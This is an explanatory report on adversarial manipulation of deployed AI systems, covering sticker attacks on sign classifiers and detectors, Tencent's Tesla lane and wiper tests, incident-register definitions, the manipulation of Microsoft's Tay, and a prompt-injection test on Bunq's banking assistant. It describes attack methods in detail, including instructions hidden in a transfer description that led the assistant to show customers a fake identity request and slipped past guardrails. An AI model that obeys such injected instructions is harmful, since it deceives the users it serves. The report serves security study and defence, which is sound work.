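# Adversarial manipulation of deployed AI systems: robustness failures or security failures?

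## What adversarial manipulation is, and when it counts as an incident

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately making an AI system fail by controlling its inputs. An attacker can do this without breaking into the software, for example by altering the road sign in front of a camera, the message a chatbot receives, or the posts a program learns from. An adversarial input is anything that someone chooses or alters for this purpose.

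Much of the discussion goes back to three cases. In 2016 Twitter users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it produced abuse too. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described how a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, reported that it could mislead a Tesla's lane recognition.

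These cases differ widely. Tay's abusers needed no mathematics and reached a live product, while the stickers were designed by optimization and fooled a model that no car on the road was using. People also disagree about what kind of failure the cases have in common. Some see them as robustness failures, which are malfunctions under abnormal or unexpected input. Others see them as security failures, in which an attacker obtains an effect that the system's protections should have prevented. Weighing the two readings requires knowing how such inputs arise, how engineers measure a system's resistance to them, and how much we can conclude from a given case.

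### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an adversarial input that someone finds by a search or optimization against a model. Often it looks normal to people. Write f for the model, x for an input that the model gets right (a photograph of a stop sign, say), and δ for a change to that input, so that x + δ is the altered photograph. The attacker picks a wrong answer y\*, such as "speed limit 45", and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

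minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y\*

The bars stand for the size of the change, for instance the total amount by which the pixels differ. This is a targeted attack because the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label.

In this form the problem is awkward to solve, because the condition is all or nothing: a candidate δ that fails gives no hint about which way to move next. Eykholt and colleagues, following earlier work, therefore start from a softer version:

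minimize λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

Here J, the loss, is a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to the answer the attacker wants, and λ sets how heavily the size of the change counts against a candidate picture. The total is the candidate's score, which the attacker can lower step by step by nudging each pixel in the direction that reduces it, while leaving the model fixed. Training a neural network works in much the same way, except that the engineer adjusts the model and leaves the pictures fixed.

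Knowing a model's internal workings makes it much easier to work out which way to nudge each pixel. An attack that uses this knowledge is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks it and has to work from outside, for example by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. An attacker without this knowledge can also try a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial example on their own model and using it against someone else's, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

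Eykholt and colleagues gave two reasons for using white-box attacks in their stop-sign work. An attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering the car, and anyone who wants to build defenses should know what a powerful attacker can do. Both are reasonable, but the first is an assumption about attackers that the experiment did not test. They suggested only that black-box attacks with physical objects "may also be possible", since other researchers had seen digital adversarial examples transfer between models. That uncertainty matters because someone who sets out to fool a car on a public road rarely has a copy of its software.

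Much manipulation involves no search for an effective input. The people who abused Tay just typed messages to it. Those messages were adversarial inputs, but calling them adversarial examples would suggest a technical effort that nobody made.

### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually report a model's average error, which is how often it is wrong on a test set of ordinary inputs that it did not see in training. This figure is sensible if the inputs in use will resemble those in the test and nobody is choosing them to cause trouble.

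Worst-case error drops the second assumption. Let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker is able to make, including no change at all. An input now counts as a failure if even one change in Δ leads the model to a wrong answer. Over n inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, the two measures are:

average error = share of the n inputs for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

worst-case error = share of the n inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ for at least one δ in Δ

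A model can have a very low average error and a very high worst-case error. For example, a hypothetical classifier mislabels 10 of 1,000 photographs of road signs, so its average error is 1%. An attacker can then put one sticker on each sign, in any of 500 positions. For 890 of the other 990 photographs, exactly one position causes a mislabeling, and for the remaining 100, none does. The worst-case error is then (10 + 890) / 1,000, or 90%.

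A careful tester could easily miss this. If she placed the stickers at random, each of the 890 vulnerable signs would have a 1 in 500 chance of getting one in the bad position, which would add about 1.8 errors to the original 10. She would measure an error rate of roughly 1.2% and wrongly conclude that stickers hardly matter. Testing random damage doesn't measure the effect of deliberate damage, even when both consist of one sticker on one sign.

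Real figures show the same gap. One of the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built had an average error of 4.3% on its test set. Their stickers fooled it in 80% of the stationary test conditions and in 87.5% of the video frames taken from a moving car. These percentages describe a few doctored signs rather than a whole test set, so they are not strictly a worst-case error. The true worst-case error is hard to measure because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists; the attacker may have searched badly.

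The worst-case figure also can't be interpreted without knowing what Δ contains. For road signs, Eykholt and colleagues let the attacker alter the sign's surface but not the background, which is roughly what someone who can reach the sign could do. For a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone, Δ includes almost everything that can be written, so the idea of a "smallest change" is of little use.

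### Three levels of evidence

A demonstration is a manipulation that researchers carry out to show that it is possible, with no victim. An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Demonstrations differ in strength depending on whether the target is a research model or a product that people can buy. The three classic cases are one demonstration of each kind and one incident.

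The researchers demonstrated the stop sign attack on research classifiers they had trained themselves, and no vehicle's braking depended on the output. They showed that physical stickers can still fool a neural network when distance and angle change. They could not tell from this experiment whether any commercial car would have made the same mistake.

Tencent demonstrated its attacks on a commercial product, which shows that models outside the laboratory can be this fragile too. Tesla responded by questioning how practical the attacks were in the real world. That is a fair question about any test in which the testers arrange the conditions.

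The attack on Tay counts as an incident. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of a case record from the American research organization MITRE, describes a coordinated attack in which malicious users tweeted offensive language at the bot. Tay learned directly from its conversations and began to generate similar material. This is data poisoning, the corruption of the data from which a model learns. An incident shows, as no demonstration can, that someone outside a laboratory had both the means and the wish to carry out an attack. It isn't necessarily more serious than a demonstration, since Tay put out offensive text, while a car that misjudges its lane could kill someone.

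MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Since September 2025, each technique has carried one of three labels (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and a "realized" one has worked for a threat actor in a real-world incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these labels and decide what to deal with first. The labels apply to techniques, not events, so one real attack is enough to make a technique "realized", even if every other known use was in a laboratory.

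Writers on the subject have used the word "real-world" loosely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes using it only when the event took place in an organization that did not want it to happen and the perpetrator meant harm. The paper then reviews published examples, most of them from ATLAS's list of case studies, and finds that many fail. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice. In others, the attack would not have served any goal that a real attacker is likely to have, or the defender could have blocked most of it with ordinary measures outside machine learning. Tay meets both conditions, but the Tencent test does not, even though it used a real car.

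### How registers of incidents draw the line

Several organizations keep public registers of things that have gone wrong with AI, and policymakers and researchers use them to judge how common a problem is. How a register classifies demonstrations of adversarial manipulation therefore affects how dangerous such manipulation appears.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have run since November 2020, at first had only one category. Its editors accumulated a growing number of reports that taught something about AI risk but described no harmful event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed splitting the collection into incidents and issues. They defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They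 took the idea from computer security, which keeps a public list of known software flaws separate from the break-ins that exploit them, and from aviation, where accidents and lesser incidents follow different reporting rules. They still considered issues important, because nobody should have to wait for a disaster before fixing a known weakness.

The Tencent work was among the entries that moved. It is still listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 159*, dated 29 March 2019, but according to a note on its page, the editors downgraded it to an issue because it does not meet the current criteria. An automatic classifier also tagged this security research by a security lab as "lack of capability or robustness", although the same scheme has separate headings for security and for malicious actors. The tag should not carry much weight because a machine assigned it, but this confusion between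 security and robustness is typical.

The current rules are stricter still about demonstrations. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes proof-of-concept security demonstrations by default, unless they led to harm or credibly came close. Under the guide, editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, adequate evidence, and harm or near harm. Near harm means a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm without intervention from outside the system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked.

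The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses.

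| Type of event | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | OECD (Perset and Aranda) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Incident | Incident |
| Near miss, averted by outside intervention | Incident | Hazard |
| Demonstration with no victim | Issue, by default | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The OECD's definition of an incident is narrower, but its monitor, a website that collects cases from the news, has not always followed it.

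In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer and science YouTuber, published a test of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025) describes how Rober put a styrofoam wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road and landscape behind it. He drove a Tesla Model Y towards the wall, reached 40 miles per hour and engaged Autopilot, and the car went through the wall. A Lexus prototype with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, stopped in front of it. The Tesla had also failed to detect a child-sized mannequin in fog and in rain, though it stopped for the mannequin in clear conditions.

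The picture on the wall was an adversarial input because Rober chose it to deceive the car. He took the idea from a cartoon and did not search for inputs that would fool Tesla's model, so the picture was not an adversarial example. The fog and rain simulated ordinary bad weather, which involves no intent to deceive. The same cameras failed in both the deliberate deception and the difficult conditions.

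There are doubts about how much the test proves. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) relays several raised by The Verge: Autopilot was apparently off during parts of the test, Rober used more than one take, and Luminar, the lidar company that supplied the Lexus, promoted the video. The Express Tribune quoted a viewer who alleged that no assistance system was on at the moment of the crash.

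Even if every doubt is unfounded, nobody was hurt and only a wall that Rober had built for the test broke. The OECD monitor's entry, *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests*, nevertheless lists the severity as "AI incident". The stated reason is that the malfunction "directly led to harm in the test environment" and points to a risk in real use. Under the OECD's own definitions, a risk in real use is a hazard, and counting the broken wall as "harm" stretches the word a long way.

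The event's label comes from language models, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. They label the event from a summary, then label each news article about it separately. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one. In this case they did differ. The model labelled an article in the magazine Inc. "incident" on the grounds that the crash into the wall was harm to property, but labelled BroBible's article on the same crash "hazard" on the grounds that the wall was a test object. Some articles also mentioned earlier fatal Autopilot crashes, and the model counted those deaths towards the label, although they had nothing to do with a painted wall. The OECD warns on the page that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

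The two registers therefore classify very similar events differently. Tencent's researchers and Rober both misled a Tesla on purpose, in tests they designed, and neither test had a victim. The AI Incident Database's editors reviewed the Tencent test and removed it from their list of incidents, while the OECD's monitor lists Rober's test as an incident because of a vote among machine-labeled news stories. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to estimate how often attackers cause harm by fooling AI systems will include Rober's test with a styrofoam wall.

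## Altered road signs and lane markings that mislead vehicle cameras

A sticker that fools a classifier in one photograph will not necessarily fool it in another. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the image, the angle shifts and the light may change. Printers also get colors slightly wrong. Eykholt and colleagues designed the Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) method to find one set of stickers that would work despite these variations.

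### How the stop-sign stickers worked

RP2 starts from the basic score, which adds the size of the change to the loss, and extends it:

minimize λ‖M·δ‖ + N(M·δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the image. Multiplying the change by M removes any part outside the permitted area, so the stickers stay on the sign. The team also used the mask to shape the stickers. They first let the change cover the whole sign, with a size penalty that favored large changes in a few spots over small changes everywhere. This revealed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then drew a mask over those spots, in shapes that a passer-by would take for graffiti, and ran the optimization again.

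The average makes the stickers work from more than one viewpoint. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, or in different light. Some are real photographs, and others are copies the team altered by computer. Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match each picture. A pattern that works only from ten feet straight ahead scores poorly on average, so the search moves away from it.

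N is a penalty for colors that a printer can't produce. For each color in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances between that color and every printable one. If the color is printable, one of those distances is zero, and so is the product.

The team's most effective stickers looked like abstract art. In the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" every time. The margin was sometimes small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the model gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "stop" 31%. For the drive-by test, the team filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 84.8% of those frames. Another set of stickers, which imitated graffiti, worked in only two-thirds of the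 stationary tests.

These results were strong, but the target was easy to attack. The white-box attack targeted the team's own classifier, which covered only 17 common American signs and labeled 91% of its test images correctly. The team used a smartphone camera and cropped every picture by hand, so the images showed little besides the sign. When they cropped more or less at random instead, the art stickers produced "speed limit 45" only 70% of the time on average, although the classifier got the sign wrong 90% of the time.

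### The dispute over detectors

A car on the road needs a detector, a model that finds the objects in a whole scene and then labels them, rather than a classifier that labels pictures already cropped to a single object. A group at the University of Illinois argued in 2017 that this difference undermined the case for worrying about altered signs.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues wrote their first paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), before they had tested any RP2 signs. They altered stop signs with older methods, printed them and drove towards them with a camera on the windshield. YOLO, a widely used detector, rarely made a mistake. In one run it labeled a stop sign as a sports ball, but only for two frames. The group concluded that a car could simply use the label that appears in most frames.

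In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) turned to RP2 itself in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's own images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The group suspected that RP2 had worked earlier because the pictures were cropped. Trimming each picture to the edges of the sign and resizing it removes much of the variation in distance and angle, so the stickers don't have to work across that variation. A detector draws its own box around the sign, never quite accurately, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time.

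Eykholt and colleagues replied briefly that their paper was about classifiers, not detectors, which conceded the point about those particular stickers. The broader hope that detectors might be immune ended in December, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled both detectors themselves, although this took large changes to the sign.

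Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) replied more fully in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapting RP2 to hide a stop sign from object detectors. Their new loss was the highest probability of a stop sign that the detector assigned anywhere in the scene, and they reduced it below the threshold for reporting an object. The stickers hid the sign from a newer version of YOLO in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors, at distances of up to 30 feet. A poster designed against YOLO also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames, so the attack transferred to some extent. They left moving vehicles and real autonomous cars to future work.

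### Sign attacks on commercial cars

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts earlier research in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a whole driving system with tracking, planning and control. The obvious next step was to test the published attacks on cars that people can buy.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three attacks, including the detector version of RP2, built each one using two publicly available types of model, and tested whether the results transferred to the cars. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both,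 which gave five targets and 30 combinations of target, attack and model type. The team drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from RP2, for which Wang and colleagues give an original transfer rate of only 18.9%, so this product was easier to fool than the academic models had been. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. A high or low success rate on research models is evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a given product.

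The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, one of which the team did not test and named only to keep the other four anonymous. It also assumes that one model can represent its whole brand.

The researchers found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. The team calls this spatial memorization, in which a car that detects a sign stores the sign and its position until it has driven past.

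Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool the detector at every moment of the approach, because a single correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose that there are m moments, that they are independent, and that the attack succeeds at moment j with probability pⱼ. Then:

chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

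chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Over ten moments, an attacker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of hiding it at all ten. An attacker whose fake sign has only a 10% chance of working at each moment has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. These calculations exaggerate the contrast because they treat the moments as independent. A sticker that works at 20 meters will probably work at 19 too, so the chance of hiding a sign is higher than 35% and the chance of faking one is lower than 65%.

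Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on research models. With white-box access, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters away. A car that retains earlier detections would have had a good chance of detecting the sign at that distance, so the estimated success rate fell to 6.6%. For another attack, transferred to models it wasn't built on, the estimated success rates were 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

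Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

A newer test on commercial cars fits the prediction that fakes are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a car recognizes as a sign. They drove cars from two leading brands past these pictures, ten times in each set-up. In 97% of the runs, the car's screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

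The pictures were reasonably well disguised. Of 121 people surveyed, only 21% saw a real sign in them, although fewer than half thought such a picture likely to appear in daily life. The bigger limitation is that Ma and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an icon appeared on the screen. They also report unnecessary emergency stops, but only in a simulator.

### Tencent's three results on a Tesla

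Tencent Keen Security Lab found a similar contrast between hiding lane markings and faking them. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three results on a Model S with 2018 software, only two of which involved misleading a camera.

In the remaining attack, the team took over the steering through a software breach, without using any image or marking. They broke into the Autopilot computer, sent their own commands to the steering system and steered the car wirelessly with a gamepad. This worked without restriction when the car was parked and at high speed with adaptive cruise control on.

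The wiper test used a true adversarial example. Tesla's automatic wipers depend on a neural network that takes images from a fisheye camera and outputs a "rainy score" between 0 and 1. The team generated 50 random patterns of faint noise, added each to a picture of a dry windshield and scored the results with the car's own software. They then moved each pattern towards a mix of its own highest-scoring version so far and the highest-scoring version of any of the 50. After several rounds, the score had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, but the picture looked almost the same to a person.

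In that digital test, the team fed altered pictures directly into the software. Nobody outside the car can adjust every pixel a camera records, so for the physical test they put a screen in front of the car and optimized the image on it. Simple speckled noise did little, but a computer-generated texture of the kind artists use to simulate stone or water set off the wipers. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* described this as showing the camera "images of water", which makes the texture sound more natural than it was.

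The lane tests mattered more for safety. The team first tried to hide a real lane line from the detector. Slight noise hardly affected the detector, even in digital images. On a real road, patches around the left line did remove it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice them. They praised the lane detector's "good robustness" and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

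They then tested whether a detector that copes so well with damaged lines would also accept a false one. In a digital image, three tiny squares on the road were enough to make it detect a lane. For the road test, they put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, in Autosteer mode, where Autopilot does the steering, treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) objects that nobody had yet shown this in real driving conditions. The objection is fair if "real driving conditions" means ordinary traffic, since the researchers chose the intersection and placed the stickers themselves.

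Later tests suggest that the weakness was real. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a test in which several small stickers led a Model S into the adjacent lane, and another in which a drone misled a Model S at night by projecting false lines onto the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test in which researchers put up a canopy with two long slits, so that the sun cast a pattern like lane lines on the ground. A car steered by a Comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that owners can add to ordinary cars, followed the pattern into cardboard barriers.

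### How Tesla's replies hold up

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response to each result. On the steering result, Tesla said that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before the team reported this research, and that it had never seen a customer affected. But according to the team, the vulnerability that gave them control was still exploitable in software version 2018.6.1 and was not fixed until version 2018.24. The 2017 fix therefore did not keep them out, although an updated car was safe from that method by the time they published in 2019.

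Tesla dismissed the wiper result because the test placed a screen directly in front of the windshield, which no driver would encounter, and because drivers can switch to manual wipers. These reasons are largely convincing. The researchers suggested that an attacker could use a screen on the back of another car, like those that show advertisements on Chinese taxis, but they did not test this. Even if it worked, it would probably just make the wipers run on dry glass.

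The reply about the lane is weaker. Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not dispute that the car steered towards oncoming traffic. Its argument relies on the driver noticing and correcting the error in time, and it offered no evidence about how often drivers would do so.

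*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver could react. However, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* notes that this attack requires white-box access and a fairly laborious installation.

Tesla's argument also fails for any car without a driver. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Crash* that driverless taxis and trucks now operate commercially on public roads. In their attack, a car with a screen on its rear drives ahead of the victim vehicle, and the picture changes according to how the victim responds, to draw it off its route. On 34 of 39 simulated routes, the attack diverted the victim to a destination the researchers had chosen. Their physical tests used a DonkeyCar,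 a small model car, so these tests don't show that the attack would work on a commercial robotaxi. Tencent's test doesn't show that either, because it involved a different system with a human at the wheel.

### What people have done on real streets

Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign has easier options than optimized stickers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign or knock it over. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

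In the best-known interference with driverless cars on public streets, activists from Safe Street Rebel, who opposed the expansion of robotaxi services in San Francisco, began placing traffic cones on the hoods of Cruise and Waymo cars in July 2023. A car with a cone on its hood would not move until someone removed the cone. The activists did not need to know anything about the software. Stopping is arguably a sensible response to an unexplained object on the hood, so this kind of interference is hard to prevent without making the car less cautious.

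It is less clear whether anyone has used an optimized sign or lane marking to cause harm. In papers from 2024 to 2026, Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all illustrate the danger with demonstrations by other researchers, not attacks on the public. This suggests such attacks are rare, but it isn't strong evidence that none has happened. A driver whose car showed the wrong speed limit would probably blame a glitch, and few people would think to examine the graffiti on a nearby sign.

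## Chatbots and AI assistants manipulated through text

A chatbot is easier to attack than a road sign because the attacker only has to type. Abusers manipulated the chatbot Tay through its open Twitter account within hours of its launch, and many of the results survive in screenshots. Ten years later, it is still unclear exactly how the manipulation worked.

### Tay's 16 hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl and resembled XiaoIce, Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China. Microsoft built Tay from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). Users soon sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Tay posted similar ones. Microsoft deleted many of these posts and suspended the account about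 16 hours after launch.

By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, an average of 100 tweets a minute, so staff could not have checked each one before it appeared. New America notes that some of the posts added to the harassment of public figures, including the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian.

Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He did not say how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out at the time.

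Lee said the stress tests were meant to make conversation with Tay "a positive experience". People who chat in good faith show how a bot behaves in ordinary use, but they don't persistently look for ways to make it praise Hitler. The difference between ordinary use and deliberate attack is much like the difference between average and worst-case error.

Tay's filtering also had gaps. Tay gave safe, prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the 2014 killing of Eric Garner by New York police, but Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters on specific terms. Both could be true if Microsoft filtered by topic rather than by word.

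On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and this run was even shorter than the first. Tay tweeted about smoking marijuana, then got stuck in a loop and told users several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. Microsoft took it down again and released a successor, Zo, that December.

### Dictated posts and learned posts

One explanation for the offensive posts is that users dictated them, with no learning involved. Users found that if they told Tay to repeat after them, it would post whatever they typed next. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason, called this "a poorly conceived piece of programming". A user could then share a screenshot of only the last line, which made the remark look like Tay's own. On this account, the function worked as its designers intended, and their mistake was to offer it to anonymous strangers.

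The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* (2016) makes this case most forcefully. It reports an analysis of tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, which found that dictation was almost always the cause. It also cites Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE, an open-source library of conversation rules, or something similar, and had failed to remove the rule for repeating. The post treats this conclusion as proof, but it is an outsider's inference. According to Wikipedia's article, it is still not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay picked up the behavior.

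The other explanation is that Tay learned abuse from the users who abused it. Microsoft encouraged this reading. It had promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and when the trouble started, it said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." If Microsoft added users' messages to the material from which Tay composed its replies, a group could change later replies by flooding Tay with abuse, which would be data poisoning.

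A small group can do a lot of damage this way if it concentrates on a subject that few other people discuss. For example, a simple chatbot might store a million user messages and answer each question by picking at random from the stored messages on the same topic. If only 20 messages concern a particular historical event and attackers add 80 hostile ones, the attackers' messages will make up less than 0.01% of the store but 80% of the bot's answers about that event. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay worked anything like this.

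Users dictated the largest group of posts. The Verge (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst copied what users had told it to repeat. Others were not copied. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up." The flyingpenguin post dismisses the Gervais reply as one of a couple of illogical examples among nearly 100,000 tweets. That is a fair point about how rare such replies were, but it doesn't explain where they came from.

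Nobody dictated either answer, but that doesn't mean Tay learned them from its abusers. Both could have come from its original training material, which Microsoft described only as "public data". Public text contains plenty of Holocaust denial and bad jokes about Hitler.

Tay's posts also did not move steadily in one direction. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now". A bot could produce such a mixture by drawing on conflicting text, whether from its users or from its original data. Staff may also have written some replies. Tay gave several almost identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and a Washington Post journalist suspected that the team had stepped in.

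The two mechanisms could also have worked together. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay both repeated the dictated phrases and added them to its vocabulary. According to the MITRE case record, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, attackers used the repeat function to skew Tay's data, and Tay then produced abuse unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

For that to happen, one person's messages must have affected the replies other people received. At launch, Microsoft described a narrower kind of learning, in which Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people (Fortune, 2016). If Tay learned only this way, the abusers would mainly have changed the replies they themselves received.

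Microsoft's later statements are too vague to settle the matter. A spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and Lee wrote that engineers were working on a "specific vulnerability". Both phrases fit a repeat function better than gradual learning. Microsoft's records of Tay's conversations and training could show whether the abuse changed later replies. Without them, dictation is the best-supported explanation for most of the offensive posts, and data poisoning is plausible but unproven for some of the rest.

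### How prompt injection works

Tay's abusers had to talk to it directly, but newer AI assistants also read emails, web pages and documents on a user's behalf, so an attacker can reach them by putting text in that material. If the assistant's language model wrongly follows that text as an instruction, the attack is called a prompt injection.

The weakness arises because the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any outside material fetched to answer it into a single stream of text for the language model. Developers can label the outside material as data, but the labels are also text, and the model may still follow instructions in that material. A sentence inside an email can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

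In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of this weakness by their security company, Blue41. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The attacker in the test only had to send the target €0.02 with instructions written in the transfer description.

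The rest of the attack happened when the customer opened the app and asked a routine question about recent transactions. To answer, the assistant fetched the transaction records, including the attacker's description, and passed them to the language model. The model followed the instructions in the description and showed the customer a fake request, apparently from the bank, to confirm their identity. Unlike an ordinary phishing email, this request appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions.

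Vissers and Van hamme write that the attack required no traditional social engineering. None was needed to get the instructions into the app, but the customer would still have had to believe the fake request and act on it. The test was a controlled demonstration on a commercial product, and Bunq has since fixed the problem.

The possible damage depends on what an assistant is allowed to do. An assistant that can only read a bank account can mislead the account's owner, as in the Bunq test, and one that can also make payments might send money to the attacker.

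### What the defenses stopped

Bunq's assistant already had guardrails, which are checks meant to catch malicious text. They caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one got through because it resembled ordinary transaction data and avoided the phrases such checks look for. The description seemed harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and the model composed a reply.

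Any single figure for an assistant's resistance to attack is hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on whether the testers adapted their attacks and how many attempts they had. A filter may stop nearly every attack in an old collection and still fail against someone who keeps rewriting the text until it gets through.

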